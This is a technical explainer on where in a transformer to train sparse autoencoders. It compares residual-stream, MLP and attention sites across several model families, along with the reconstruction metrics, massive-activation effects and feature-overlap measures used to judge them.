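# Where to train sparse autoencoders in a transformer: residual stream, MLP outputs, attention outputs and layer depth

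## Where in a transformer can a sparse autoencoder be trained?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to try to break them into parts that a person can understand. Studying the model one neuron at a time works poorly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

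The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the text or of the computation) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are present on any one token (a word or piece of a word). An SAE is trained to recover these directions from a large sample of activations, and researchers call the set it learns a dictionary.

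A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on activations from a particular layer and component of the transformer, called its site, and can only find what is present there. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model used in much of the early work, has twelve layers, and each layer produces several different vectors for every token, so there are many possible sites.

### One transformer block as two additions

A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of blocks (also called layers) then updates that vector. Each block has an attention sublayer followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, block $l$ does the following at token position $i$:

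$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Each sublayer computes an output from the vector and adds it back to the vector. This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

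Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel (GPT-2 Small has 144 in all, twelve per block), and each head $h$ goes through the same steps:

1. For every position $j$ up to the current one, the head multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_V^h$ to get a short value vector, $v_j^h = W_V^h x_j$. It often has 64 or 128 entries.
2. The head takes a weighted average of these value vectors, $z_i^h = \sum_j a_{ij}^h v_j^h$. The weights $a_{ij}^h$ are positive and sum to one, and separate matrices compute them by comparing position $i$ with each position $j$.
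3. An output matrix $W_O^h$ maps $z_i^h$ back to the full width of the stream.

In practice, programmers join the $z$ vectors of all heads into one long vector, $z_{\text{cat}}$, and multiply it once by a single large $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions agree:

$$W_O\, z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_h W_O^h z^h$$

The identity matters when choosing a site. Each head has its own block of coordinates before $W_O$, so one can see which head supplied what, but after $W_O$ the heads' contributions are added together in the same coordinates.

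The MLP works on one position at a time. A matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ projects the stream up to a hidden layer, typically four times as wide, a non-linear function $g$ acts on each hidden entry separately, and a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ projects the result back down:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} x)$$

The hidden entries after $g$ are the model's neurons. Because $g$ acts on each entry separately, there is some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. There is much less reason to expect this of the residual stream's coordinates. If you rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before (ignoring normalisation).

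The residual stream vector also has to carry information between far more neurons than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier MLPs contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later MLPs contain about as many again.

### The available sites

Activations can be collected at seven points in a transformer block, listed below in the order they are computed. The widths are for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind with 26 layers.

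| Site, in order of computation | Symbol | Width in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the block | $x^{l-1}$ | 2,304 |
| Concatenated head outputs | $z_{\text{cat}}$ | 2,048 |
| Attention output, after $W_O$ | $W_O\, z_{\text{cat}}$ | 2,304 |
| Residual stream between the sublayers | $x^{\text{mid},l}$ | 2,304 |
| MLP hidden activations | $g(W_{\text{in}} x)$ | 9,216 |
| MLP output | $\text{MLP}(x)$ | 2,304 |
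| Residual stream leaving the block | $x^{l}$ | 2,304 |

The last row is the same vector as the first row of the next block. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) lists a feedforward dimension of 18,432, twice the 9,216 in the table, because it counts both halves of a gated hidden layer, in which one half multiplies the other. The concatenated head outputs (eight heads of 256 entries) are slightly narrower than the residual stream in this model, whereas in GPT-2 Small the two widths are equal.

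The equations above leave out normalisation, the rescaling that keeps activations at a manageable size. Most modern models normalise the input of each sublayer but not its output. Gemma 2 normalises both, so its "MLP output" could mean either the vector that comes out of $W_{\text{out}}$ or the rescaled vector that the model adds to the stream.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a large collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, uses the MLP output after this second normalisation, but for attention it uses the concatenated head outputs $z_{\text{cat}}$, which come before both $W_O$ and the normalisation. In GPT-2 a fixed linear map connects $z_{\text{cat}}$ to what the residual stream receives, while in Gemma 2 there is also a rescaling that varies from token to token. SAEs with the same label in two models may therefore describe somewhat different things.

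### An accumulated state and its increments

The difference between sites that matters most is the one between the residual stream and everything else. The stream is an accumulated state. A sublayer output is a single increment to it, roughly as a deposit is to a bank balance. (The concatenated head outputs and the MLP's hidden activations are intermediate steps towards an increment, so they belong on that side.)

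Suppose the MLP in block 2 adds to the residual stream a direction that marks French text. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it, though they also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. If nothing removes the French direction, a dictionary trained on the stream after block 8 can contain a latent (one learned unit of the dictionary) for French text, even though block 8 had nothing to do with French. A dictionary trained on block 8's own MLP output would have no such latent unless that MLP also wrote along the French direction.

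A dictionary trained on the residual stream describes what information is available at a given depth, but doesn't show where it came from. Training on the output of an MLP or attention sublayer isolates what that component contributed, and leaves out information that bypassed it in the residual stream.

The same difference appears in the standard test of an SAE, in which researchers swap its reconstruction into the running model. If they replace the residual stream, every later block receives only the reconstruction, whereas if they replace one sublayer's output, the rest of the stream still reaches later blocks unchanged.

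### The autoencoder itself

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of latent activations $f(x)$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vectors $d_i$ are the columns of the decoder matrix, and they are the dictionary's directions. If $x$ has $n$ entries, $M$ is usually far larger than $n$: Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. With that much room the network could rebuild $x$ in countless uninformative ways, so the training loss adds a penalty on the latent activations to the squared reconstruction error:

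$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The penalty pushes most latents to exactly zero on any given token, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity. The directions $d_i$ need a fixed length, or the penalty has to account for their length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$, with no gain in sparsity. Later variants replace the penalty or the ReLU, most commonly with TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token, or with JumpReLU, which zeroes every latent below a learned threshold.

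Only the number $n$ in these formulas depends on the site. The loss does not include how the model uses $x$ afterwards, so Bricken and colleagues could treat a latent's effect on the model's output as an independent check on that latent. The same training method can be used at different sites with a few adjustments. Activation sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so Lieberum and colleagues rescaled each site's activations to a common size, which let settings such as $\lambda$ transfer more reliably.

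How well an autoencoder architecture works can also depend on where it is trained. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used one shared matrix for the encoder and decoder. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream, but some loss on MLP data.

Some related methods don't require the input and output to be the same vector. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, and a crosscoder's latents span several layers.

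### How researchers score a dictionary

The sparsity measure is L0, the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. L0 means little without a measure of reconstruction accuracy, since an SAE can always reconstruct its input more accurately by using more latents.

For accuracy at the site itself, the common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

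$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over the dataset. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always predicting the average scores 1. The division matters when comparing layers whose activations differ in size. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on residual stream activations from every layer and chose FVU because raw squared error would have favoured the layers with the largest activations.

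FVU ignores whether the missing part was important to the model. Delta loss addresses this. Researchers run the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and record how much its prediction loss rises. Loss recovered puts the same rise on a scale, by comparing it with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with } \hat{x} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{original loss}}$$

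If a model has a loss of 3.0 and an SAE on one MLP's output raises it to 3.2, the delta loss is 0.2. If zeroing that MLP output gives a loss of 4.0, the SAE has recovered 1 − 0.2/1.0, or 80%, of the loss. An SAE on the residual stream that also raises the loss to 3.2 damages the model equally but gets a higher score. Zeroing the stream removes nearly everything the model has computed, so the loss might rise to 11.0, which would make the score 1 − 0.2/8.0, or 97.5%.

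This problem makes loss recovered a bad way to compare sites. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. The result looks far worse by the measure they prefer, because GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for their main dictionary on MLP activations, meaning that its reconstruction raised the loss by 21% as much as deleting the MLP would. The gap between 79% and 98.2% doesn't show which site is better.

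The remaining standard statistic is the share of dead latents, which waste capacity because they never activate over a long run of text, often 10 million tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. The dead share rose with dictionary size, from roughly 2% of 1 million latents to 35% of 4 million and 65% of 34 million. Much of this seems to depend on training technique. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, but 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE after changing the initialisation and adding a loss term that reactivates dead latents.

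None of these numbers measures whether a person can make sense of the latents. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary that uses one latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a direction for each one, but nobody would learn anything from it. To judge interpretability, researchers still rely on reading samples of the text that activates a latent, or on having another language model read them.

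### Early choices of site

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) learned the first of these dictionaries for a transformer in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They used a single dictionary for the outputs of all 12 layers of BERT. They reasoned that if each layer's output in the residual stream is the sum of everything the layers below have contributed, the same directions should recur across layers. Their method was sparse coding rather than an autoencoder, so it had no encoder and found the coefficients for each activation vector by solving an optimisation problem.

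Two papers introduced the autoencoder version in 2023, and they chose different sites. Cunningham and colleagues described a method for the residual stream, the MLP or the attention sublayer, but mainly studied the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The residual stream was a natural target because there is little reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

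Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP's hidden activations in a one-layer model. Earlier work had shown how to analyse a one-layer attention-only model without decomposing its hidden states. Adding an MLP made that impossible, so they had to decompose the MLP activations. Using one layer also removed the question of depth and made each latent's effect on the output nearly linear, and therefore easy to check. They acknowledged that their results might not carry over to deeper models, but cited others' multilayer work as reassurance.

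Attention was the next site. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the concatenated head outputs, before the output projection $W_O$, for every layer of GPT-2 Small and for single layers in two other models. They trained one SAE per layer instead of one per head to capture features that several heads produce jointly. They expected to find the same features after $W_O$, since it is linear, but trained before it because the decoder weights then show which heads each latent comes from. Their SAEs often used fewer than 20 latents per token and recovered more than 80% of the loss.

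In mid-2024, the two leading efforts to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to large models each used a single layer of the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream partly because it is narrower than the MLP's hidden layer, so an SAE on it needs less compute to train and run.

Templeton and colleagues were also concerned about what they call cross-layer superposition. Training doesn't necessarily confine a feature to one layer, so a model may spread it over several, and an SAE trained on any one MLP would then capture only part of it. The residual stream sums the parts from earlier layers but lacks those that later layers have yet to add, and they concede that their choice only partly sidesteps the problem. They chose a middle layer because they thought it was likely to contain interesting, abstract features.

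Gao and colleagues trained their autoencoders at deeper layers, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and at layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 Small. They wanted a layer late enough to hold many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. The two groups had much the same aim but chose quite different depths, which suggests how little anyone knew at the time about where in a model the useful features are.

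Lieberum and colleagues noted later in 2024 that work on more modern models had normally trained a residual-stream SAE at one layer, and that some of the most prominent examples were on proprietary models that outsiders could not examine. They released more than 400 SAEs, covering the concatenated head outputs, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They used largely the same training recipe so that other researchers could compare sites within a single model.

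## At which site is reconstruction error most costly?

In Gemma 2, reconstruction error raises the model's loss most in the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention heads in the middle of each model, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At each site they trained SAEs of the same width with several sparsity coefficients and tested them on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. At matched L0, FVU was roughly the same at all three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream than for the other two.

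So two SAEs can miss the same share of the variance at their own sites, but one can harm the model much more than the other. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is due to the relative size of the activations. Earlier layers can affect later ones only through the residual stream, and any one sublayer usually adds only a small fraction of it, so even a large relative error in a sublayer's output is a small error in the total.

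### Why equal FVU can mean unequal damage

To compare errors at two sites we need a common scale, and the variance of the residual stream is a natural choice. If a sublayer output carries a fraction $\rho$ of the stream's variance, then

$$\text{error as a share of the stream's variance} = \rho \times \text{FVU}$$

Suppose an MLP output carries 1% of the stream's variance. An SAE on that output with an FVU of 0.2 leaves an error of 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002 of the stream's variance. An SAE on the stream with the same FVU leaves an error of 0.2, which is a hundred times as much. To match the MLP SAE's error, the stream SAE would need an FVU of 0.002.

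Later blocks read only the sum, so an error affects them the same way whether it entered through the MLP output or through the stream. The 1% is an illustration, and the calculation ignores direction. A small error along a direction that later layers depend on can do more harm than a large error elsewhere. Still, the effect of direction would have to be very large to offset a factor of 100.

This doesn't make the stream a bad place to train an SAE, because a stream SAE also replaces much more of the model. Gemma 2's layers are numbered from 0, so the stream after layer 12 is the sum of the embedding and 26 sublayer outputs. If these were uncorrelated, their variances would add up to the variance of the stream. Reconstructing each of them at an FVU of 0.2 would then also give the stream an FVU of 0.2, even before counting the effect of early errors on the inputs of later blocks. Real sublayer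 outputs are correlated, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that much of the extra damage comes from replacing everything computed so far instead of one sublayer's output.

### How loss recovered can reverse the order

Loss recovered makes residual-stream SAEs look better than SAEs trained on sublayer outputs, because zeroing the residual stream increases loss much more than zeroing one sublayer's output. This can reverse the ranking of two SAEs.

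An SAE can recover a larger share of the loss than an SAE at another site and still raise the loss more. Suppose zeroing one MLP output raises the loss by 0.1, and replacing that output with an SAE's reconstruction raises it by 0.01. The SAE has recovered 90% of the loss. If zeroing the residual stream raises the loss by 8, and replacing the stream with an SAE's reconstruction raises it by 0.16, that SAE has recovered 98%, even though it raises the loss sixteen times as much as the MLP SAE.

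A common alternative is mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average instead of with zeros. It has the same problem. Lieberum and colleagues point out that mean-ablating the residual stream also affects the loss far more than mean-ablating a single layer. Delta loss needs no such baseline, so it is better for comparing sites within one model.

### Do later suites agree?

Three later collections of SAEs cover the same kinds of site in other models, and only one repeats the Gemma 2 result. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer and sublayer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They again found that delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream and that FVU was roughly comparable across sites. They give no numbers for the gap, and their plots show only residual-stream SAEs. The two Gemma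 projects also share several authors and most of a training recipe, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication.

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) report the opposite result for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They trained SAEs on every layer and sublayer, with about 50 latents active per token, and found that residual-stream SAEs generally outperform those at other sites on L0, explained variance and delta loss. They conjecture that cross-layer superposition, the spreading of one feature over several layers, adds noise to the training of sublayer SAEs. If so, sublayer SAEs should have a clearly higher FVU than residual-stream SAEs, but in Gemma 2 they don't.

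Part of the Llama result may come from how the team measured explained variance. They divide the error by $\lVert x \rVert^2$ instead of by the variance, which gives the SAE credit for the average activation. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2$$

At a site where the two terms on the right are equal, an SAE with an FVU of 0.2 would appear to leave only 0.1 unexplained. Reconstruction therefore looks better than it is at sites with a large constant component.

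This can't explain a lower delta loss, which is the more surprising claim. Their wider SAE on the residual stream after layer 15 raises the loss by 0.162. If the general pattern holds there, an SAE on a single MLP or attention output would have to raise the loss by more. That is hard to believe unless the sublayer SAEs reconstruct very badly or those outputs matter far more than their size suggests.

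Results for Alibaba's open Qwen3 models fit neither pattern. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at all three sites in every layer of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. SAEs on the residual stream and the MLP output tended to recover the model's performance better than SAEs on the attention output. The team suggests that attention outputs depend more on interactions between tokens, so errors there may have a larger effect on what the model does next.

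In the 4B model, the MLP SAEs in the middle layers explained notably less variance than the attention SAEs, yet MLP SAEs recovered performance better. In the 1.7B model, residual stream and MLP SAEs recovered most of the performance in the first two layers, much less in layers 2 to 4, and gradually more in deeper layers. The ranking of sites may therefore differ between layers.

It is unclear how reliable the Qwen3 ranking is, because He et al. give no formula for the measure behind it. They call it delta loss but describe it as the extent to which performance recovers. If it is a form of loss recovered, attention SAEs could score badly simply because zeroing an attention output does less harm than zeroing an MLP output.

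| Model | Attention site | Error at the site itself | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Before $W_O$ | Roughly equal | Residual stream worst |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Before $W_O$ | Roughly equal | Residual stream worst |
| Llama-3.1-8B | After $W_O$ | Residual stream generally best | Residual stream generally best |
| Qwen3-1.7B | After $W_O$ | Substantial variance explained at all three | Attention worst |
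| Qwen3-4B | After $W_O$ | MLP worst in middle layers | Attention worst |

The suites differ in training recipe, attention site and measure as well as in model, so their disagreement isn't good evidence that the models themselves differ. The Gemma result is the best current answer because it uses the clearest measure and fits the arithmetic, but neither non-Gemma suite confirms it.

None of the three later suites compares interpretability across sites either. The Llama and Gemma 3 teams scored only residual-stream latents, and the Qwen3 team left broader tests of interpretability to future work.

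### How error changes along a text

All these figures are averages over tokens, and they hide a different pattern at each site. Lieberum and colleagues tracked reconstruction loss by token position for SAEs with 131,000 latents in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. At every site the loss is close to zero at the start of a text and rises quickly over the first few tokens. Then the curves separate:

- For attention SAEs, the loss keeps rising but is essentially flat after about 100 tokens.
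- For MLP SAEs, it peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly.
- For residual-stream SAEs, it keeps rising, as it does for attention, but levels off more gradually.

The curves had a similar shape at other layers, dictionary widths and sparsity settings, and in the smaller model. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that attention is most useful for tracking long-range dependencies, which matter more once there is plenty of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do a lot of local processing that needs little context, such as recognising short sequences of words. This explanation assumes that a sublayer's output is harder to reconstruct where the sublayer does more useful work, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

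Measurements of delta loss by token position were too noisy to support strong conclusions. Delta loss appeared slightly lower for the first few tokens, particularly at the residual stream.

The length of the test passages can therefore affect a comparison between sites. Short passages should make residual-stream SAEs look better relative to MLP SAEs, because the residual stream's error is still rising after the MLP's has peaked. Error can also keep growing beyond the training length. He and colleagues tested their Llama SAEs on texts of 8,192 tokens and found that reconstruction loss over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, while L0 rose from 50 to 55.

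### A few huge activations can distort FVU

Massive activations cause a more serious problem with averaging. These are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early MLPs write them into the residual stream, and they help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention largely regardless of their content. Because FVU depends on squared distances, a few tokens with massive activations can account for most of the variance at a site.

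Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect on the residual streams of ten language models. They looked at the first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which the activations vary most. In the middle layers, PC1 carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If $w_1$ is its share, FVU splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

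The last term covers everything outside PC1, which Delisle and Tan call the content. An SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, because so much of the training loss depends on it, so the first term nearly vanishes. That leaves

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1 - w_1}$$

If PC1 carries 99% of the variance, the error in the rest of the activation is about 100 times what the reported FVU suggests. Delisle and Tan found the approximation accurate to within 0.2% in nine of the models. The table gives their results for five of these, using TopK SAEs with 64 latents per token on the middle-layer residual stream.

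| Model | Variance along PC1 | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 0.080 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.208 | 0.089 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.089 |
| GPT-2 Small | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 0.115 |

The Qwen SAE misses a third of the content and raises the loss by more than the Gemma 2 9B SAE does, even though its FVU is only about 1/180 as large. The corrected figure ranks these two SAEs correctly, but it doesn't reliably predict damage across models either. Pythia-70M had the lowest content error of the nine, at 0.113, but the second-highest delta loss, at 0.176.

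The distortion also depends on depth. In Pythia-160M, which has twelve layers, the first principal component carries 21% of the variance after layer 1, about 93% after layers 3 to 5 and 45% after layer 10. FVU can therefore make a middle layer look much easier to reconstruct than an early or late one even when it isn't.

This affects some released SAEs much more than others. Delisle and Tan divided the FVU outside PC1 by the total FVU, so a ratio of 1 means no distortion. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for each of Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. It was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope, a separate set of residual-stream SAEs for Qwen models.

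Much of this comes from preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs normalise each token's activation before encoding it. For one GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 on normalised activations but 10.9 on the original ones. The Qwen Scope team removed activations of extreme size during training but didn't publish their cutoff. When Delisle and Tan applied their own cutoffs, which removed only about 0.8% of activations, the ratio fell to about 1.03. The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope teams both left out the special token that starts each text, which probably helped. Excluding the first position cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B because massive activations also occur at other positions.

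The distortion is small for Gemma Scope, so the finding of roughly equal FVU across sites in Gemma 2 still holds. It is also small for Llama Scope, so massive activations probably don't explain the good scores of its residual-stream SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, the true error in the stream's content is about twice what FVU suggests. If the sublayer outputs don't have the same problem, the fit in Gemma 3 is worse at the residual stream despite the "roughly comparable" FVU. Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs only on the residual stream, so their results don't show whether the sublayer outputs are affected. The Qwen3 results need the most caution, because He and colleagues describe no filtering of extreme activations.

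Errors in a single sublayer output usually do little harm, but massive activations also produce an exception to this. In several models, Delisle and Tan picked early MLPs that write strongly along the middle layer's PC1, and removed that direction from the output of one MLP at a time. For layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the loss from 2.6 to 10.9, while removing a random direction had no effect. Restoring the stream's PC1 component at the middle layer barely helped, so most of the harm must have happened between the MLP and that layer. Layer 3 of Qwen-2.5-7B gave a similar result, but in Gemma 2 2B neither of the two MLPs they tested mattered much. In some models, then, an SAE on one particular MLP output could greatly increase the loss by missing a single direction.

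### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair comparison between sites requires at least the same model, layer and tokens, with the same passage lengths and the same treatment of special tokens and extreme activations. The SAEs should also have the same architecture, width and amount of training data. Even then, SAEs of equal width may not have equal capacity if more latents are dead at one site than at another. The comparison should also specify the exact sites, since an "attention output" can come before or after $W_O$ and an "MLP output" before or after normalisation.

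Comparisons between sites should use delta loss and error as a share of the residual stream's variance, and should report any dominant direction separately. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at each site still shows how well an SAE fits its own training data, as long as everyone subtracts the mean the same way.

L0 is harder to match fairly across sites. Fifty active latents per token are plenty for describing one MLP output but few for describing the residual stream, which sums everything the model has computed so far. Lieberum and colleagues estimated how much each active latent affects the score of the correct next token. They found that this effect becomes more diffuse as L0 rises, most noticeably in residual-stream SAEs, so an extra active latent is not quite equivalent across sites.

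The number of active latents each SAE should be allowed depends on the purpose of the comparison. Replacing one activation at a time at equal L0, as the Gemma Scope comparison did, makes sense for measuring how much damage one SAE does. Finding out which site gives the more faithful description of the model's computation up to layer 12 would require replacing all 26 sublayer outputs at once and comparing the result with a single SAE on the residual stream. With 50 active latents each, the sublayer SAEs would use 1,300 per token, so a fair test would allow the residual stream SAE far more than 50.

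## Do different sites in one layer yield different features?

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the activations at their sites equally well and still contain quite different latents. A stream dictionary can include features from earlier blocks, as in the French-text example, while a sublayer dictionary should contain only what that sublayer adds.

Attention and MLP latents should also differ from each other. Only attention moves information between positions, so its latents should often depend on earlier text. He et al. propose a similar division for Qwen3, in which the MLPs and the residual stream process complex meaning and store facts, while attention tracks relations between tokens. They offer this as an explanation for their reconstruction scores, not as a finding from examining the latents.

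Every sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, so a perfect dictionary for the stream would include nearly every feature the sublayers write. A dictionary trained in practice will probably miss some of these features because they make up too small a part of the stream. For example, the training loss of a JumpReLU SAE typically includes a fixed penalty for each active latent, so using a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than the penalty.

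A feature can be present in the residual stream's activations and still be missing from the stream SAE's dictionary, because leaving it out may add little to the reconstruction error. Suppose a feature makes up 10% of the squared length of an MLP output, and the MLP output's squared length is 1% of the stream's, so the feature makes up only 0.1% of the stream's. If both sites are rescaled to the same size before training, leaving the feature out adds a hundred times less error for the stream SAE than for the MLP SAE. The gap is smaller if earlier layers also wrote the feature to the stream.

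### Counting shared latents

The direct test is to count the latents that two dictionaries share. A latent in an MLP dictionary matches one in a residual stream dictionary if their decoder directions are nearly parallel. For a dictionary trained on concatenated head outputs, each decoder direction must first be multiplied by $W_O$ to put it in the stream's coordinates.

The count is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two dictionaries trained on the same site also differ. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) provides one for the MLP output at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. It compares two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights, each with 262,144 latents and 64 active per token. It counts a latent as shared if the other SAE has a latent with similar encoder and decoder directions (cosine similarity above 0.7 for both). Only 4.81% of latents were shared.

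If a residual stream dictionary shared only 5% of its latents with an MLP dictionary, this wouldn't show that the two sites hold different features, because two dictionaries trained on the same MLP's outputs may share no more than that. This baseline overlap probably depends on dictionary width and on the threshold for counting latents as shared, so researchers comparing sites should measure it for their own dictionaries.

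The latents that do recur are mostly copies of individual neurons. In 4.39% of latents, the encoder and decoder both point roughly along the output direction of the same neuron. Of these neuron-aligned latents, 83.4% recur in the second SAE, compared with 1.2% of the rest. The neuron-aligned latents account for 19.2% of activations, so the two dictionaries overlap more if latents are weighted by how often they activate.

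There is some reason to expect real differences between sites, because the most reproducible part of this MLP dictionary is tied to the neurons of one MLP, whereas the residual stream sums the outputs of neurons from many layers. A residual stream dictionary could still contain the same directions, but there is less reason to expect it to.

Another way to match latents is to pair each one in the first dictionary with exactly one in the second. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes this method for following features from layer to layer. The method is less suitable for measuring overlap, because every latent is paired even when the other dictionary contains nothing similar.

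### Are induction features unique to attention?

The boldest claim about a difference between sites concerns induction, in which a model predicts that a repeated sequence will continue as it did before. If a text contains "blackboard", split into the tokens "black" and "board", and "black" appears again later, induction predicts "board". Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of latents of the form "this token is next by induction" in attention dictionaries, and hypothesised that such features are unique to attention.

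They examined the "board" latent, from the second layer of a two-layer model, in most detail. They wrote a simple rule to identify text where induction predicts "board", and strong activations of the latent matched the rule closely. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases where the rule applied but the latent stayed inactive. They read all 68 and judged that "board" wasn't a sensible prediction in any of them, often because induction favoured another token more strongly.

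This is good evidence that the latent represents induction, but not that MLP dictionaries lack such latents. For the second claim, Kissane and colleagues rely on not knowing of any induction features from earlier MLP dictionaries. Few such dictionaries existed at the time, and the best-studied one, by Bricken and colleagues, came from a one-layer model. The standard induction mechanism needs two layers of attention. A head in one layer records which token came before each position, and a head in a later layer uses that record to find where to copy from. A one-layer model can't do this, so the absence of induction features from its dictionary is very weak evidence that MLP dictionaries in general lack them.

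Whether the claim is true also depends on what counts as an induction feature. If the term covers only finding an earlier match and copying what followed, only attention can produce one, because an MLP can't look at other positions. But if it covers any latent that activates when induction predicts "board", an MLP could well have one. The MLP reads the residual stream after attention has written to it, so it could respond to the induction signal and strengthen the prediction or combine it with other information.

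The claim is even harder to defend for the residual stream. The attention layer adds its output to the stream, so the signal for "board" must be there, at least until a later component removes it. A stream dictionary might still not give it a separate latent. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and one induction latent for each would fill a large dictionary that also has to represent everything else in the stream.

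Researchers could test the hypothesis by applying Kissane and colleagues' rule to MLP-output and residual-stream dictionaries at or after the layers where induction heads operate.

### Words with more than one meaning

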